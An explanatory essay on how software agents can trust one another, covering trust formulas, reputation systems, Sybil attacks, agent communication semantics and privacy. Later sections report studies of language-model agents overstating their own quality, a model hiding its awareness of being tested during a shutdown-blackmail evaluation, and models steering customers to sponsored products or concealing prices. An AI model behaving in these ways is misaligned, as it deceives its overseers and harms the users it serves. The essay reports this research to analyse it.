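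The agent could do the same without being attacked, because its maker earns a commission. Every signature would be valid, the order would match the mandate, and the receipts would prove the traveller had authorised the purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tests AP2 against prompt injection, notes more generally that the protocol can't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

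The limit caps the traveller's loss at $90. A limit of $320 would reduce it to $10, but if the cheapest fare that week was $330, the agent would buy nothing. To set the limit well, the traveller has to know roughly what the flight should cost, which is part of what they wanted the agent to find out. Adding "the cheapest available" to the mandate wouldn't help much, because the airline that checks the order knows only its own fares and wants the sale.

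Crispo and Christianson noticed that some people delegate jobs they could do themselves because they are short of time, while others delegate because they don't know how to do the job. People in the second group may never learn what strategy their agent used, so it is hard for them to set tight limits or to recognise bad service afterwards.

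## Deciding which other agents to trust

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose in a bad deal, but it doesn't help the agent find a good partner. Maes's users could watch their own agent for weeks before relying on it, but a shopping agent that meets an unknown seller has no such history. Researchers in the 1990s worked on ways for an agent to use its own experience to calculate how far to trust another agent, and to learn from the experience of others.

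### Marsh's formulas

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, defines three kinds of trust for an agent. Basic trust is the agent's general readiness to trust, based on all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent to do a particular job. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

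Marsh represented each kind of trust as a number from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. He excluded +1, which would mean blind trust, because he thought that trusting someone involves considering them.

To decide whether to cooperate, the agent calculates two numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = risk ÷ (competence + general trust) × importance

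Utility is what the agent stands to gain, from −1 to +1, and importance is how much the job matters to it, from 0 to 1. Marsh gave the example of dice in Las Vegas, where the possible winnings are enormous but playing has little importance because a rational gambler doesn't expect to win. Risk and competence are the agent's own estimates. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold.

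Suppose the Boston traveller's agent is considering a ticket seller it has used before. It puts the utility at 0.8, the importance at 0.9 and its general trust in the seller at 0.6, so its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.43. With a risk of 0.3 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) × 0.9, or 0.21. The agent's situational trust is above the threshold, so it buys the ticket. If the seller wants full payment weeks before issuing the ticket, the risk might rise to 0.7. The threshold would then be 0.48, and the agent would refuse.

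An agent calculates general trust from similar past dealings, and Marsh let agents with different dispositions calculate it differently from the same history. If earlier dealings with the seller produced trust values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a realist uses the average, 0.6. A pessimist uses 0.3 and refuses even the low-risk purchase, while an optimist uses 0.9 and accepts even the risky one.

Marsh wanted important jobs to require more trust, but the formulas don't achieve this. Importance multiplies both the trust and the threshold, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. In the example, the agent will buy whenever the risk is below 0.62, whether the trip is a holiday or a job interview. Marsh also gave a version for urgent jobs that divides the threshold by importance, so importance does affect that decision.

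Marsh himself listed several faults. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so an agent that expects to lose from a deal and also distrusts its partner ends up with positive trust. He called this behaviour Machiavellian. Negative trust can also make the threshold negative. Suppose the agent rates a seller's competence at 0.2 and its general trust in the seller at −0.7, with a risk of 0.5 and the same utility and importance as before. The threshold is −0.9 and the situational trust is −0.5, which is higher, so the agent buys from a seller it considers both incompetent and untrustworthy. Marsh called such thresholds nonsensical and thought he might take trust out of that formula again. He had said at the start that he would rather be obviously wrong than imprecise, and the precision of his formulas makes these faults easy to find.

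A buying agent has more difficulty judging a seller it knows nothing about. Marsh has the agent estimate such a seller's competence by multiplying its basic trust by the importance of the job. This estimate depends on the agent's temperament and uses no information about the seller. Marsh suggested that membership of a professional body could provide some evidence, because such bodies set standards for their members.

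### Trust as a set of beliefs

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, thought a single number for trust left out what an agent most needs to know. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, 1999) describes their argument, made at a 1998 workshop, that trust consists of a goal and several beliefs. The agent must believe that its partner can and will do the job, and that relying on the partner is better than not doing so. If the partner has intentions of its own, the agent must also believe that the partner intends to do the job, won't change its mind, and knows it can do it.

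Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, calculate an agent's degree of trust in a partner by multiplying its confidence in three things: that circumstances will allow the job, that the partner has the ability, and that the partner will do it. Suppose circumstances score 0.8 for two ticket sellers. One scores 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for willingness, and the other has the reverse. Both get 0.36, but they need different treatment. Holding back payment until the ticket arrives gives the less willing seller a reason to deliver, but does little for the less able one, which may need a simpler order.

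Castelfranchi and Falcone accepted the use of numbers but objected to using a number without the beliefs that justify it. A weakness of their formula is that it treats the three estimates as independent. They also say that a capable partner is better at creating opportunities and dealing with obstacles, so the estimates affect one another. They usefully add a limit on acceptable damage, so that an agent can refuse any deal in which the possible loss is intolerable, however unlikely the loss and however large the gain.

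Some people at the workshop doubted that trust in the partner mattered, since people want the protection of a contract instead. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that a contract only adds another party to trust, the authority that enforces it.

### Reputation scores

An agent can learn more about a stranger from those who have already dealt with it. In *Simulated social control for secure Internet commerce* (1996), Rasmusson and Janson argued that open markets need this kind of social control as well as technical barriers such as passwords. A barrier offers no protection once an intruder gets past it, and it can't stop a properly registered seller from cheating. Social control assumes that some participants are dishonest and helps the others avoid them.

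A reputation system collects ratings after each deal and combines them into a score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, took their rule from statistics. If a seller has *r* good dealings and *s* bad ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the expected chance that the next deal will be good, if every possible chance was equally likely before any ratings came in. A half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to each count. The rule produces these scores:

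| Record | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 |
| New name, no dealings | 0.50 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.50 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.25 |

The two scores of 0.50 illustrate Castelfranchi and Falcone's complaint. Nobody knows anything about the new seller, while the other seller is known to cheat half its customers. The full statistical distribution behind each score distinguishes the two sellers, but a buyer who sees only the scores can't tell them apart.

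### Why cheats change their names

The seller with a score of 0.25 would need six good dealings in a row to get back to 0.50. It can get the same score at once by registering under a new name. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, therefore designed a system called Sporas in which nobody's reputation can fall below a newcomer's. New users start at 0 and can rise to 3,000. After each deal, the reputation R changes by

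(1/θ) × Φ × (rater's reputation) × (W − R/3,000)

W is the new rating, from 0.1 to 1, and θ is roughly the number of recent ratings that count. Φ is close to 1 for most users but smaller for those near the top, so their reputations change more slowly. If θ is 10, a seller with a reputation of 1,500 gains about 99 points from a perfect rating by a buyer with a reputation of 2,000, but only about 5 if the buyer's reputation is 100.

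Sporas removes the reason to change names by treating every newcomer as badly as the worst cheat. Zacharia and Maes considered this its main limitation, because honest newcomers have to accept worse deals until they have established themselves.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that poor treatment of newcomers is hard to avoid when people can change their names. They studied a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, and no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. If established players treated newcomers well, cheats would change their names to get the same treatment.

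Markets can escape this result only by making new names harder to get. One way is to charge an entry fee, but a $50 fee won't deter someone who expects to steal $5,000, and it keeps out honest people who can't pay. Another is to give each person a single pseudonym for life. Zacharia and Maes rejected this because some people have good reasons for keeping several identities. Their example was a mailing list where Greek and Turkish Cypriots discussed politics, and some members might not want people in their own community to recognise them. eBay and Amazon compromised by letting users trade under a pseudonym while keeping their real identities on file in case of fraud.

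### False ratings

A cheat can also use many names at once. If the seller with two good deals and eight bad ones creates 20 false customers, and each reports one good deal, its beta score rises from 0.25 to 0.72. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, showed that such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. Participants could require every identity to solve a difficult puzzle at the same time, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant could still pass for ten people.

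Giving less weight to unproven raters helps. In Sporas, a rater with a reputation of 0 has no effect, so the 20 false customers would achieve nothing until they had built up reputations of their own. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a new market from getting started, because nobody would have enough reputation to raise anyone else's. Zacharia and Maes gave the users in their first simulation a starting reputation of 300. Jøsang and Ismail also discount reports by the rater's standing. Suppose a rater has a record of eight good deals and two bad ones. If that rater reports ten good deals with a seller, the report counts as 2.5 good deals.

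Zacharia and Maes's other system, Histos, follows chains of ratings outwards from the buyer, much as people ask friends of friends. In a simulation, two users whose honest reputations were 900 and 600 gave each other perfect ratings in every other deal. A plain average raised them to 1,921 and 1,781, while Histos gave them 960 and 619. If no chain connects the buyer to the seller, Histos falls back on Sporas.

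Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would turn up in person and each receive one online identity. This would prevent fake customers, provided people were willing to travel. A software agent can't attend, so it would have to trade under its principal's pseudonym and share a reputation with the principal's other agents.

Even real customers may not give honest ratings. Zacharia and Maes observed that eBay's users were reluctant to give their trading partners low scores. Jurca and Faltings, in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, asked why an agent should report anything at all, and proposed that broker agents pay for reports in a way that rewards honesty. The payment has to exceed what the agent would gain by lying, which is difficult to arrange if a rating affects a large sale. Cheats could also move to another website because, as Yu and Singh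 (2002) noted in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, most reputation systems covered only one.

### Good behaviour until the large deal

Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just in time. Jøsang and Ismail report that two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making some honest sales. The ratings for the honest sales were accurate, but the men tried to use their reputations to profit from a fraud.

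Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from larger sales. A seller with 50 honest $10 sales normally has a beta score of 0.98. If every $100 of sales counts as one sale, the score is 0.86. A good reputation then costs more to build, but someone planning a $135,000 fraud may still be willing to pay for it.

Another remedy is to give old ratings less weight. In one of Zacharia and Maes's simulations, a user performed at 0.8 for a third of the time and at 0.3 from then on. By the end, a plain average would still be about 0.47, whereas Sporas adjusted in fewer than 20 ratings. This approach works well against a gradual decline but is no use against a single large fraud, because all the recent ratings before it are good. It also discards evidence. If each new rating reduces the weight of older ones by 10%, a seller with a perfect record can't get a beta score above 0.92, even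 after 1,000 deals.

For one very large deal, a buyer may do better to ignore the score and use Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on acceptable damage, although this means missing some deals with honest sellers.

### When language-model agents describe themselves

An agent that hands work to other agents may have no ratings to consult, only what those agents claim about themselves. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested what happens when some of them exaggerate. In a simulation with ten agents, three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, which put their claims above everybody else's. Prakash then assigned 100 tasks by each of three methods, and repeated the test on a smaller scale with real Claude models:

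| How the agent was chosen | Simulation: average quality (0 to 1) | Real models: average score (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest claim about itself | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Choosing by the agents' own claims was worse than choosing at random because it selected an exaggerator every time. But when Prakash varied the number of agents, how many of them exaggerated, and by how much, choosing by claims did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated substantially.

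The test with real models is weak evidence. It used ten reasoning tasks and three agents: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that was told to answer in one or two sentences and claimed to be the best. Sonnet judged the answers, including its own. Choosing agents by verified scores did no better than choosing at random in this test. The method was almost guaranteed to succeed in the simulation because Prakash gave it each agent's true quality, which somebody would have to measure in a real market.

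Prakash proposes labelling every quality score with its source: the agent itself, observation of its past work, a trusted third party, or an outside benchmark. A buyer could then ignore scores that agents give themselves. No infrastructure exists yet for issuing and checking the trusted labels.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a fuller reputation system for agents that do software work, with separate records for each type of task that include how strictly the results were checked. For example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. A newer agent has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all checked by experts. Separate records favour the newer agent, whereas a single overall score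 would probably favour the first.

Agents would also put up collateral, which they could lose for bad work. This would let a newcomer earn trust without a history, but only if it could afford the collateral. The system would store proofs of its records on a blockchain so that no single operator could delete them. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design. They acknowledge that nobody has a good measure of how strict a check is, that agents may learn to pass known tests without being competent, and that agents and checkers could collude. Using several randomly assigned checkers would make collusion harder, but expert checks are already expensive.

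### A record that outlives the agent

Reputation systems rely on sellers behaving in the next deal much as they did in earlier ones. This is reasonable for people, who change slowly, but the operator of a language-model agent can replace its model overnight and keep the agent's name.

Suppose an agent has 200 good dealings and no bad ones, giving it a beta score of 0.995. Its operator switches to a cheaper model, and the next ten deals go badly. The score falls only to 0.95. If each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score instead falls from 0.92 to 0.37. That is a much better warning, but it still comes after ten customers have had bad deals.

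The market could instead clear an agent's record whenever its model changes. A reliable operator would then be treated as a newcomer after each update. This would also help cheats, since an agent with a score of 0.25 could return to 0.50 by announcing an update, without changing its name. Clearing only the good ratings would remove this incentive, but it would penalise an operator who had just fixed a fault.

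Prakash warns that even verified scores go out of date when a model changes. New instructions can matter as much as a new model. The two Haiku agents in Prakash's test ran the same model and differed only in their instructions. Each entry in Chishti and colleagues' records includes the agent, the task, the result, the type of check and the time, but not the model version or instructions. Notarised transcripts like those Grigor and colleagues use could show which model an agent ran, but many operators keep their instructions secret.

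Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between ability and willingness suggests keeping one record of how well a particular version of an agent does the work, and another of whether the company that runs it delivers what it sells and refunds customers for mistakes. A new model makes the first record out of date, but much of the second still applies unless the company is sold or starts taking commissions. The company could put up a deposit for a version with no record yet, but whoever decides whether the company loses the deposit will need evidence of what the agent promised.

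## Rules for agents' messages that outsiders can check

People can tell whether an agent broke a promise only if they know what its messages meant. In the 1990s researchers designed agent communication languages, which gave each type of message a standard meaning so that agents from different makers could deal with one another. Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) observe that this work usually started from the theory of speech acts, which treats speaking as action. For example, someone who says "I promise to pay" is making a promise, not describing one.

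### Meanings based on beliefs

The first widely used language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a US defence research programme. A KQML message names its type, sender, receiver and content, so one agent can "tell" another that it is raining. KQML treats every agent as if it had a store of facts. A "tell" message reports what is in the sender's store, and an "ask" message requests something from the receiver's. But KQML at first had no formal definitions, and research groups developed dialects that other groups' agents could not interpret.

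The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this by defining its messages in logic. The standard that FIPA (2002) published has 22 types of message. Before agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ, this condition must be true:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. In words, the sender i must believe φ, must not believe that the receiver j already has a view on it, and must intend j to come to believe it.

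Suppose an airline's agent informs the Boston traveller's agent that two seats are left at $380. The traveller's agent may conclude that the airline's agent believes this and wants to be believed. According to FIPA, whether the traveller's agent should accept the statement depends on how far it trusts the airline's agent to be sincere and reliable.

The condition rules out some ordinary remarks. For example, an agent can't close a negotiation by repeating "so the price is $380", because it believes the other agent already knows the price.

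A more serious problem is that FIPA defines many other messages as forms of "inform". An agent that agrees to do something only informs the other agent that it intends to do it. If the airline's agent agrees to hold a seat and drops that plan a minute later, it has still complied with the definition, provided it intended to hold the seat when it sent the message. FIPA acknowledged that an agent might want to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but left such cases outside the standard, even though agents are supposed to bargain.

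### Wooldridge's verification problem

FIPA did not require agents to use every type of message, but an agent that used one had to follow its definition. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked how anyone could tell whether it did. He called a language's meanings verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to them. The observer has to do three things:

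1. Take the condition that the language attaches to a message, such as "the sender believes that two seats are left".
2. Work out from the agent's program what is true of the agent whenever it sends that message.
3. Check that the condition follows.

A programmer could check a condition such as "the variable called *seats* equals 2" by reading the code or demanding a proof. An observer can't check a condition about a program's beliefs this way, because there is no agreed rule for translating the program's state into a list of beliefs.

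Suppose the airline's program contains a list labelled "beliefs", which includes "two seats are left", while another part of the program uses the true number, 90, to set fares. One observer could say that the agent believes what is on the list, and another that its pricing shows it believes 90 seats are left. If a second airline's program had no such list, an observer could attribute almost any belief to it. Describing a program as believing things is often useful, but more than one such description may fit. Without a rule for choosing among them, the airline could make its agent conform just by stating in the documentation that the list records its beliefs.

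Moreira and colleagues defined messages for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language that gives each agent an explicit store of beliefs. An observer who can inspect the store can check what the agent believes. This works for a team that writes all its agents in AgentSpeak. It is much less useful in a market, where sellers choose their own programming languages, keep their code private and could put a false entry in the store.

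### Commitments that both sides can see

In 1998, Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, proposed defining a message's meaning by what it publicly commits the sender to, instead of by agents' beliefs. Human institutions often work like this. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the money, even if they never intended to pay. Singh's later paper *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* argued that definitions based on beliefs don't suit independently built agents, because nobody can determine those agents' beliefs in a uniform way.

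A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and something the debtor will do if the condition is met. Researchers write it like this:

C(seller, buyer, buyer pays $20, seller delivers the book)

Here is how such a commitment might develop, with deadlines added:

| Event | State of the commitment |
| --- | --- |
| The seller's agent offers to deliver a book within five days of payment if the buyer pays $20 by Friday | Conditional: the seller owes nothing yet |
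| The buyer's agent pays on Thursday | Unconditional: the seller owes the book by Tuesday |
| The book arrives on Monday | Kept |
| Alternatively, Tuesday passes and no book has arrived | Broken |

If the buyer's agent doesn't pay by Friday, the offer lapses and neither agent has broken a commitment. The buyer can also release the seller from the commitment. Singh let agents cancel their own commitments, but only under further rules. For example, a seller might be allowed to cancel after payment only if it returned the money.

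Without the deadlines, the buyer could never show that the seller had broken the promise.

Neither side needs to know anything about the other's program, but both need to see the relevant events. They can check the bank's record to agree on whether the $20 arrived. If the seller claims to have delivered the book and the buyer denies it, they need evidence beyond their messages, such as a signed receipt from the courier.

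Singh wanted designers to publish sets of commitments for whole markets, with roles such as buyer and seller that any company's agent could take on. A seller's agent might have to answer every request for a price, honour each price for an hour, and quote the same price to everyone during that hour. A buyer can check the first two rules without help. To check the third, buyers must compare their quotes with each other, or someone who sees all the messages must compare them.

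### Checking code and checking conduct

Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, considered these checks necessary if agents were to take responsibility for legally binding contracts. They asked what an observer can verify with different kinds of information about an agent: its internal workings, its observable behaviour, and the rules it is supposed to follow.

An observer who has an agent's code can try to prove that the agent will always follow the rules for its messages, but one who sees only its behavior can just check whether it has followed them so far. Such an observer can tell that an agent failed to deliver a book by Tuesday, but not whether it met a condition about its beliefs. In an open market, companies keep their agents' workings private, so the agents' language has to define messages in terms of things that outsiders can observe.

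These two kinds of check give very different assurance. Suppose a seller's agent delivers every order below $1,000 but keeps the money for larger orders without delivering them. Someone with the code could find this rule before the first sale, but someone who had only watched small orders arrive would have found no breach. Good ratings have the same limitation, since a seller can earn them before committing a first large fraud.

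A proof about the agent's code covers future orders, but only the parts that the program controls. It might show that the agent always tells the warehouse to send the book, but not that the warehouse has the book or that the courier will find the house. Observing the delivery checks all of these, though only after the buyer has paid. For a large order, a careful buyer would want both the proof and the observation, but would probably get only the observation.

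### What happens to sincerity

Without conditions about beliefs, the rules can't distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose the airline's agent says that two seats are left when there are 90. It may have used an outdated database, or it may have been trying to rush the traveller into buying. The record of commitments is the same in both cases. The difference matters to the traveller because the airline can fix a database, but a seller that lies to hurry its customers will probably do it again.

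One reply is that FIPA's condition offered no protection against lying, because nobody could check it. Under Singh's approach, an agent that informs another can commit itself to the statement being true. If the statement is false, the sender is answerable whatever its motive, much as a shop must honour a guarantee on a kettle it sincerely believed would work. Singh also allowed rules about sincerity, provided they included criteria for judging what an agent believes. Pitt and Mamdani (2000), in *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, likewise discussed moving from a sincerity condition to "ethical" agents, and treated this as partly a legal matter.

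The reply works well for statements that someone can check later, such as the number of seats. It works less well for "this is the lowest price we will accept", which is true only if it correctly reports the seller's intentions. The buyer can instead ask for a different commitment, such as a refund of the difference if the airline sells a similar seat for less within a week. That protects the buyer's money without anyone having to establish the seller's intentions.

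Neither approach prevents an agent from misleading people with true statements. The airline's agent could say, accurately and sincerely, that two seats are left at $380 but not mention the 40 at $350.

### Reading beliefs from a language model

Wooldridge's second step looks less hopeless for language models than it did for programs in general. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it is working on. Researchers can record these numbers and have begun to translate them into English.

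In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two additional copies of a language model together. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers rewarded both copies when the rebuilt activation was close to the original, so a description has to contain a good deal of information about the activation.

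Researchers at Anthropic used a method that translates a model's activations into text to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the translation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

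This is good evidence that a model can represent something important without saying it. It is less direct evidence about lying, because the model left out a suspicion but did not assert anything it took to be false. The translations themselves could also contain false details, because the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

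Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Because a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future, Lindsey's team at Anthropic considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read activations directly.

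Even a perfect translation would not provide the independent observer Wooldridge wanted, because the traveller's agent has no access to the activations of the airline's model. It would have to rely on a report from the airline or the company that runs the model. The airline could also falsely write "two seats are left" in the model's instructions. The model would then believe this and repeat it sincerely, and the translation would correctly show that the model was not lying, even though the airline was. A commitment to the truth of the statement handles this case better because it makes the airline responsible whether the model was lying or misinformed.

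Translations could be more useful to the company that operates an agent. If the agent has given a customer false information, the company can examine the activations to find out whether the model's internal representation of the facts was also wrong.

### What a payment message commits its sender to

In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) argued that designers should stop looking for one small set of message types to suit every purpose. The standard meanings were rarely precise enough, so developers added their own undocumented ones. Chopra and Singh recommended that each application define its own messages in terms of commitments.

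AP2, the payment protocol in which agents sign mandates, comes close to this. Its messages concern particular purchases, and none depends on what an agent believes. When the airline signs its description of the order, it in effect commits to providing that seat for $380 if the traveller pays. When the traveller's agent signs the closed mandates, it commits the traveller to paying for that order and no other. Anyone with the right public keys can check the signatures.

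The signed messages cover only part of the dealings. They don't establish that the flight took off, so a traveller whose flight never leaves still has to bring a dispute. The agents may also have exchanged messages in ordinary language before the order. If the airline's agent wrote that only two seats were left, and the signed description doesn't repeat this, the mandates don't commit the airline to its being true.

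Another problem is that these commitments are between the traveller and the airline, and don't cover the agent's duty to the traveller. Suppose the buyer's agent in the earlier example pays $20 for the book when another shop is selling it for $14. The agent pays on time, the seller delivers on time, and an outside observer finds that everyone has kept their commitments. If the shops sign their offers and the agent has to hand all of them to its owner, the owner can see whether the agent turned down the $14 offer. But if the agent never asked the cheaper shop for a price, no message will show the owner that the book was available for $14.

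## Loyalty, privacy and legal responsibility

People who delegate to an agent want it to keep their secrets as well as find them a good price. In *Less Is More*, Nicholas Negroponte (1994) compared software agents to butlers. A good butler answers the phone, recognises the callers and may tell a white lie for his employer. He can do this because he knows the household, so a brilliant stranger could not replace him.

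What a butler knows about an employer can also be used against that employer. Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Laboratory, pointed out that plenty of butlers and maids had testified against former employers. He thought people were comfortable with an agent that knew a lot about them if it stayed in their pocket or car, but were less comfortable, rightly, with one out on the network. A year later, in *000 000 111*, Negroponte (1995) predicted that courts would agonise over whether agents could testify against their users. He wanted agents on the network to be tamper-proof, and he worried about "agent-napping".

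Courts have since faced a similar problem. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that legal privilege did not protect documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had prepared with Anthropic's Claude while planning his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff found that Heppner had no good reason to expect confidentiality. Heppner had used Claude to write and think, but an agent that also reads its user's mail and pays the bills would hold far more information that a prosecutor could request.

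### A different name for every site

One defence is to keep no records. In June 1997 the telecommunications company Lucent opened a public trial of the Lucent Personalized Web Assistant (LPWA), which let people register at websites without giving their real names. *Consistent, Yet Anonymous, Web Access with LPWA* (Gabber, Gibbons and colleagues, 1999) explains how it worked. The user logged in with an e-mail address and one secret password. When a site asked for a username, the user typed a two-character code, and LPWA replaced it with an alias on the way to the site.

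LPWA calculated the alias from the user's address, the secret and the site's domain name. A user therefore had the same name on every visit to the *New York Times* and an apparently unrelated one at a travel site, so the two companies could not discover a shared customer by comparing their lists. Each site also got its own alias e-mail address, from which LPWA forwarded messages to the user. If junk mail arrived at the travel site's alias, the user knew who had sold the address and could block that alias alone.

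LPWA computed each alias afresh, so it needed no table linking aliases to people. Gabber and colleagues counted this as a protection, since an outside agency would find no such records to demand. The protection is only partial, because a court could instead demand the secret key that LPWA stored on its own machine and used to turn alias addresses back into real ones when forwarding messages. The designers warned that anyone who had this key could undo the users' privacy.

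The trial attracted more than 40,000 users, about 40% of whom logged in more than once. But an alias protects people only as long as they give the site nothing else that identifies them, such as a postal address or card number. It is therefore suitable for reading a newspaper but not for buying an airline ticket, which requires a real name.

### The PISA project's job-seeker

In *Privacy incorporated software agents*, John Borking (2000) of the Dutch data protection authority proposed building privacy protection into the agent. The European Union funded the resulting project, PISA. The NRC Institute for Information Technology's *Privacy Incorporated Software Agent (PISA)* describes it as a three-year collaboration starting in January 2001.

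The central component was an "identity protector", which replaced a user's real identity with a pseudo-identity. It could sit between the user and the agent, so that the agent never collected personal data without the user's consent. Or it could sit between the agent and the outside world, so that the agent knew its user's identity but could reveal it only when a task required it.

Borking's main test case was a job search. The agent carries a profile with the user's work history, skills and disabilities, and compares it with employers' vacancies under a pseudonym. After a match, the user decides whether to give their name. The pseudonym would stop an employer from rejecting people because of their names, but a detailed profile can identify someone even without a name. In a small town, an employer who reads about a 58-year-old former harbour pilot with a hearing loss may know who it is.

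Patrick's model of why people accept agents gave weight to clear communication, and he wanted the job agent's interface to make European privacy law usable. In *From Privacy Protection to Interface Design*, Patrick and Kenny (2003) reported preliminary tests of the interface with college students. The prototype scored 72% for how well it worked, 76% for ease of navigation and 42% for looks.

The comments were more informative than the scores. The students had trouble understanding privacy concepts, such as how long a company may keep data, and why they would need the protection. When they entered sensitive information, a small agreement popped up asking for their consent. Some appreciated this, some found it annoying, and some ignored it because they assumed all pop-up windows were advertisements.

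These tests covered only setting up and launching an agent, with a simulated system behind the screen, so they are no evidence that the agent kept anything private. According to the project's official results, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, users can't in the long term trust every computer an agent runs on. To be protected on an untrusted computer, the agent would have to make decisions on encrypted data, which still needed much research.

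### Agents that somebody else pays for

Borking thought the danger was even greater when users rent an agent from a third party. An identity protector can hide a job-seeker's disability from employers, but it doesn't help much if the company that runs the agent also sells recruitment advertising. The company already has the profile, and it can earn more by showing some vacancies first. Shopping agents can have the same conflict of interest. A shop may offer an assistant that recommends its own stock, a platform may charge sellers for a good position, and a free assistant may depend on advertisers.

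The computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). One practical reason he gave was that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become the art of controlling those agents, by bribery, hacking or whatever else worked. In *My Problem with Agents*, he added that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", which would learn how agents make decisions and design offers to attract them, as flowers attract bees. He argued that people without this knowledge would become invisible, and found this especially worrying for agents that choose medicines or a child's education.

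Lanier was more concerned with how agents would change their users. He argued that people who believe a program is smart defer to it, then simplify their own tastes and habits to fit its categories, so the agent seems to understand them because they have become easier to understand. He accepted that users could avoid this by inspecting and editing the agent's profile of them, but said the program would then no longer be an agent, because the user would be in charge.

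That last step is unconvincing, because an employer can read and correct a secretary's instructions and still leave the secretary to do the work. Maes's mail agent likewise filed messages by itself, even though its users could correct its predictions and set its confidence thresholds.

Maes answered some of these criticisms in an interview with the website Edge. She agreed that people lose skills they hand over, as they lost mental arithmetic to the pocket calculator. She proposed designing agents so that people keep the skills they care about. For example, a news agent that selects articles may narrow its user's view over time, but one that highlights articles in the full newspaper keeps the reader from missing anything important while leaving the other articles visible.

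Maes answered the charge that agents diminish people well, but her answer to the problem of bribery was weaker. The interviewer suggested that in practice the agent would belong to a search engine or a bookseller. Maes replied that the information an agent holds must belong to its user. She pointed to a standard proposed by Netscape and Firefly, the company commercialising her group's work, that would require websites to ask the user for each piece of personal data. Such a standard would limit what an airline can learn about a traveller, but the agent's owner could still rank the airline that pays it a commission first, without passing on any data.

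### Whose interests language models serve

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. In another, GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option 94% of the time. In 24% of cases, Qwen 3 Next concealed prices that made the sponsored product look bad.

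Most of the models put the company's interests ahead of the customer's in many of the situations. Their behaviour depended on how much reasoning they did and how well off the customer seemed to be. The researchers had told the models which products were sponsored, so the results show how easily a company can get a model to act against its customers' interests, but not how often companies do so.

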